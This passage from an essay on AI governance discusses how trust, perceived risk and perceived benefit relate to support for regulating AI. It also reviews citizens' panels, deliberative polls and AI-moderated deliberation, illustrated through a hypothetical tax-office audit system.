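| Predictor | Correlation with support for a slowdown | Standardised coefficient without perceived risk | Standardised coefficient with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −.28 | .09 | .08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −.41 | −.21 | −.10 |
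| Trust in AI systems | −.46 | −.38 | −.18 |
| Perceived risk | .60 | not included | .51 |

On its own, trust in government goes with *less* support for a slowdown. The sign changes in the regressions because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of .68) and AI systems (.62), and people with those kinds of trust see less need to slow down. Controlling for trust in AI systems alone is enough to remove the negative association:

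(−.28 + .46 × .62) / (1 − .62²) = .01

Once trust in companies is also controlled for, the relationship between trust in government and support for a slowdown becomes slightly positive, meaning that among people with the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI, those who trust the government more are a little more supportive of a slowdown. Without these controls, the Americans who trust their government most are less supportive than average.

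Bullock and colleagues also used a broader measure of trust in government, which raised the coefficient for trust from .09 to .23. Two of the measure's three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks regulation can work has a reason to support it, whether or not they trust the people in office.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in government and support for regulation in their seven countries. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, a milder demand than slowing it down. In both studies, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor in the American data, and adding it to the regression with the broader measure raised the explained variance in support for a slowdown from 28% to 46%.

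An overseer who tries to win trust may also weaken public support for strict rules. In the 47-country model, people with more confidence in institutions and safeguards also had much more trust in AI systems, and in the American survey, people with more trust in AI systems were less supportive of restrictions. Neither result establishes causation, but if both reflect causal effects, an authority that reassures Lotte about the audit system also makes her less likely to demand strict rules for it. This does no harm if the authority has found the errors and had them corrected, but if it has only told her that the system is safe, she may stop asking for the inspections that would have found those errors.

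## What the evidence means for citizen engagement

Before the data protection authority approves the audit system, it could ask a mini-public of citizens chosen by lot to study the system and recommend what to do. Governments, research institutes and companies have tried this with AI, partly to win trust. A mini-public may affect its members quite differently from the far larger number of people who only hear about it.

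### From the lottery to the official response

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024), in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, describes each step of a panel that Belgium's government held in early 2024. The organisers invited 16,200 people, of whom 1,170 (7%) volunteered. They picked 60 volunteers who roughly matched the population in region, language and sex, with extra places for young people. They paid each member €320 and arranged childcare, so that lack of money or time would keep fewer people away.

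The panel met for three weekends. Members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts, worked in small groups and voted on each part of the final text. Their task was to say how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what Europe should focus on over the next five years. They agreed on nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that the law should treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as high-risk.

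A lottery doesn't guarantee a typical group when 93% of those invited don't volunteer. At the start, members rated their agreement that AI has many useful applications at 4.9 out of 5 on average. British respondents in Pickering and colleagues' survey gave a nearly identical statement only 4.29 out of 7. The countries differ, but such a large gap probably means that people who already saw uses for AI were more likely to volunteer. Organisers could correct for this by asking volunteers about AI and using their answers to balance the panel.

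The panel had little chance to change the law because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before its first weekend. The organisers had also asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations, which gave politicians few proposals to accept or reject. Members presented their work to politicians and companies in May, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024).

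The Citizens' Biometrics Council in Britain is an example of a fuller response. The Ada Lovelace Institute set it up in 2020, and its 50 members considered technologies such as facial recognition. Their task was to decide which uses of biometric data, such as scans of faces or fingerprints, are acceptable, according to the Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). The Council called for a strong legal framework, according to the website Interface.

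In November 2022 the British data protection regulator asked members of a citizens' biometrics council to judge its plans for biometric data. Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step in the right direction* reports that the 30 participants saw significant progress but doubted that enforcement would work. The regulator could improve its own guidance, but only parliament could pass a new law. In 2025 the UK still lacked the framework the members had asked for and relied on a patchwork of laws (Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*).

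The People's Panel on AI had no such regulator to respond to its recommendations. Its members, from across England, spent a week in autumn 2023 following the British government's AI Safety Summit and attending events around it. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Three months later, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (Connected by Data, 2024) described a policy brief and a talk by two members at an industry conference. Connected by Data, which ran the panel, could publicise the recommendations but couldn't commit any government to responding to them.

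### How deliberation changes members' views of AI

The best figures on perceived personal benefit come from deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta. These polls ask participants the same questions before and after they deliberate. The share who thought AI had positive impacts on their everyday life, work and personal life rose after deliberation in all ten samples, which came from nine countries (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The average rise was 7.6 points, with a range from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 points in Turkey.

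In the United States, the share of participants who were positive rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum and from 38% to 47% during the 2025 forum. The starting share was about 12 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a larger change than either forum produced.

Part of the rise may come from people making up their minds. In the 2025 forum, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. The share who agreed that such glasses would help them do what they want in daily life rose from 30.5% to 35.8%, while the share without an answer fell from 15% to 8%. Among those who did answer, agreement was

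before: 30.5 / 85 = 36%

after: 35.8 / 92 = 39%

so the rise shrinks from about five points to three. The lab also surveyed a control group that didn't attend, but its report compares the two groups only before the forum. Some of the change might have happened without any deliberation.

Members also became more supportive of restrictions. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. People can therefore come to expect more from AI and still want firmer limits on it. This fits the weak link between perceived benefit and views on regulation in the American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.

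In Belgium, members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Greater expected benefit is unlikely to explain this, because their belief that AI has useful applications was already at 4.9. Perceived risk changed much more, with worry about AI falling from 3.5 to 2.8 and the belief that it threatens employment from 2.9 to 1.5. Something similar may have happened in the People's Panel. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that the panel's members became more hopeful as they learned the limits of current systems, and that AI seemed "less magical" to them and more like a tool. However, the Belgian figures come from only 60 people, with no control group, and the choice of experts may have influenced the results.

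### Whether members come to trust the organiser

A European Commission vice-president told the Belgian panel she hoped its members would now trust politicians and institutions more, but their trust barely changed. Trust in the federal government, which organised the panel, went from 2.9 to 3.0 out of 5, and trust in the European institutions went from 3.5 to 3.4. Members' belief that citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues rose more, from 3.8 to 4.4.

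The members answered the second questionnaire before any government had responded to their work, so they had little new reason to trust government. *Scaling Up* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reviews earlier studies which found that deliberation can raise participants' political trust by making them feel that others take their views seriously. The Belgian organisers could have tested this by asking members again a year later, once they knew what had happened to their messages.

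Deliberation can also give people reasons for distrust. The Citizens' Biometrics Council concluded that neither government nor industry had made the case that the public could trust them with biometric surveillance (Biometric Update's *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance*). An organiser who measures success by higher trust would count that as a failure, even though the independent legal review that followed also found the existing protections inadequate.

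### What people make of a panel they only hear about

Almost everyone affected by the audit system will be outside the panel. To find out how people outside a panel react, Germann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020/21. Participants first said whether they wanted a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then read a fictional account in which the final decision went against their preference. The researchers chose unfavourable decisions because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it is made.

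A third of participants read that no citizens' assembly had been involved. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the decision that parliament or voters then made. The rest read that an assembly had shared their own view, but parliament or voters had overruled it. The table shows the effects on two scales from 0 to 10, with figures that are not statistically significant in brackets.

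| Change in the process | Perceived fairness | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice is followed, instead of no assembly | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice is overruled, instead of no assembly | +0.45 | (+0.14) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Holding a citizens' assembly made people on the losing side of a decision more willing to accept it, but only if the assembly's advice was followed. Even then, the increase was just over a fifth of a standard deviation. Letting everyone vote had twice that effect. Whether politicians or voters overruled the assembly made no clear difference.

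The experiment can't isolate the effect of following advice, though. Among participants who didn't get the decision they wanted, the assembly had disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it wasn't. Some may have accepted the loss more easily because fellow citizens who had studied the issue disagreed with them.

In the experiment, assemblies made the process seem more legitimate to people with low trust in politicians but made little difference to those with high trust. If this holds for AI, a panel would do little to change Lotte's acceptance, since she trusts the tax office, but it might persuade a neighbour who doesn't. Citizen influence could then partly make up for missing institutional trust. This is still a guess, because the experiment was about basic income and measured perceived legitimacy rather than acceptance.

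Ignoring a panel may also do harm. Germann and colleagues found no damage from a single overruled recommendation, but a similar Belgian experiment on transport policy, by van Dijk and Lefevere, found that legitimacy suffered more when the authorities ignored two out of two recommendations than when they ignored one. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites that experiment as evidence that the gains can reverse. Governments often disregard advice. Germann and colleagues note that France rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and changed another 37%, which left about one in ten intact.

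A panel also can't affect people who never hear of it. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their Citizens' Assembly, but the Belgian AI panel was surprised by how little interest the media took in its work. If one person in twenty hears of a panel and the authority follows its advice, the Irish result implies that average acceptance rises by

.05 × 0.58 = 0.03

points on the ten-point scale, too little for any normal survey to detect.

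### Showing gains, giving influence, or both

If personal benefit better predicts acceptance, the tax office should show people what the audit system achieves. It could invite taxpayers to watch a trial and publish how much unpaid tax the system found and how many honest people it spared from an audit. The Stanford forums suggest that learning about AI can raise the benefit people expect for themselves. A demonstration only works if the gains are real, and the office wouldn't learn from it which errors people would refuse to tolerate.

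The institutional trust view supports giving citizens influence. The authority could let a panel set conditions before the system starts, promise a reasoned reply to every recommendation and invite the members back to check, as the British regulator did. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, and reports a call for a permanent citizens' assembly. The Irish experiment also supports giving a panel real influence, since decision-makers gained little from advice they ignored.

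If trust shapes the benefit people expect, the two approaches work better together. A citizen panel could choose how to test the audit program and publish the results itself, so that people who doubt the tax office's figures would get them from citizens who had checked them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about good results, a citizens' check, both or neither. If good results raise acceptance more when citizens have checked them, benefit and trust reinforce each other. If the results and the check each add the same amount with or without the other, the office could pursue benefit and trust separately.

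When people in Germany chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries, they readily gave up stakeholder involvement for better predictions. This is a good argument against using panels to win approval. A ministry that only wants a popular system should probably spend its money on making the system work better.

The evidence is a weaker argument against using panels to make decisions. The German respondents received ready-made success rates, but with a real system, someone first has to find out what goes wrong and for whom. A self-employed taxpayer may know which unusual but honest deductions a program is likely to misread. The average respondent was willing to trade involvement away, but people who have faced a false accusation may not be, and the average response doesn't settle whether those people should have a say.

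### When engagement becomes persuasion

After the first Meta forum, MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* told advertisers that people seem to accept AI more the more they discuss it. It said companies could benefit from teaching consumers about AI through advertising campaigns, an interpretation that treats deliberation as a way to sell AI.

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, make a similar charge against the Belgian panel, whose sessions they attended. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating an appearance of public influence to build support for policies already chosen. They point out that the panel's questions took the development of AI for granted. The more than 40 experts came largely from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. The organisers also changed the experts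 for the last weekend because they worried that members had become too critical. Members filled in the second questionnaire at the end of the panel, so the rise in their trust in AI may partly reflect the change of experts.

However, the members went beyond endorsing official policy. They proposed stricter treatment of deepfakes, taxes on profits made with AI, and penalties for systems that harm the environment without enough benefit to society. Press Club Brussels reports that their concerns still did not closely match the content of the AI Act. Petit and Oleart could reply that the text also calls for heavy investment in European AI, much as the EU was already planning. The panel had much more room to criticise how Europe develops AI than to question whether it should.

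The wording of the question can therefore reveal an attempt to persuade. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum of 503 people in India and the United States, held with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. It mainly asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Members could ask for limits, but they weren't asked whether to reject agents altogether. By contrast, members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council could answer that a use was unacceptable. The tax office would already have decided to introduce the audit system if it asked Lotte only how to do so.

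Acceptance may rise because people learn that a system is better than they thought, so a rise alone does not prove manipulation. Fair evidence should also be able to turn people against a bad system. The Stanford members grew more opposed to glasses that start recording on their own, which offers some reassurance that evidence can do this.

*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justification from those in power, and that mini-publics can sideline such demands by serving the authorities. If so, even a well-run panel on the audit system could not replace taxpayers, journalists and opposition parties who challenge the tax office on their own initiative.

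### Letting AI run the discussion

Organisers increasingly use AI to moderate discussions and summarise arguments, which makes large panels cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment that tested whether this puts people off. Each of 1,850 Germans read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising opinions. The experiment randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and the other three to humans.

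People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations). They also expected lower-quality deliberation, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). They were especially wary of AI summarising or organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but rated its fact-checking much like a human's.

This "AI penalty" depended on what people thought of AI. Each extra point of perceived benefit to society reduced the penalty on willingness by 0.07, and each point less of perceived risk reduced it by 0.13. For someone one standard deviation above average on benefit and one below average on risk, the penalty is

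0.30 − 0.07 × 1.35 − 0.13 × 1.33 = 0.03

so it almost disappears. Whether people felt that technology in general helped them in their daily lives made no difference. This counts slightly against personal benefit as the explanation, though the question wasn't about AI. The experiment didn't measure trust in whoever organises the deliberation.

Participants only read descriptions, and experience may change their minds. The Stanford forum used an AI-assisted platform to manage the queue of speakers and encourage quiet members to talk. More than 90% of the American members agreed that it gave everyone a chance to participate, while 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group. But these people had agreed to join, and anyone put off by an AI moderator may not have.

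That is a particular problem when the topic is AI itself. Take a town where half the people are sceptical of AI, and 8% of each half would normally volunteer for a panel. If an AI moderator lowers the sceptics' rate to 6%, they make up

6 / (6 + 8) = 43%

of the volunteers, and the panel leans towards approval before anyone has spoken. Balancing it by age and region would not fix this, but balancing it by attitudes to AI could.

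*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) goes further and describes AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save their users the time a panel takes. Lotte could then have a say on the audit system without giving up three weekends. But she would also miss the chance to question experts and argue with other taxpayers, which might have changed her mind.
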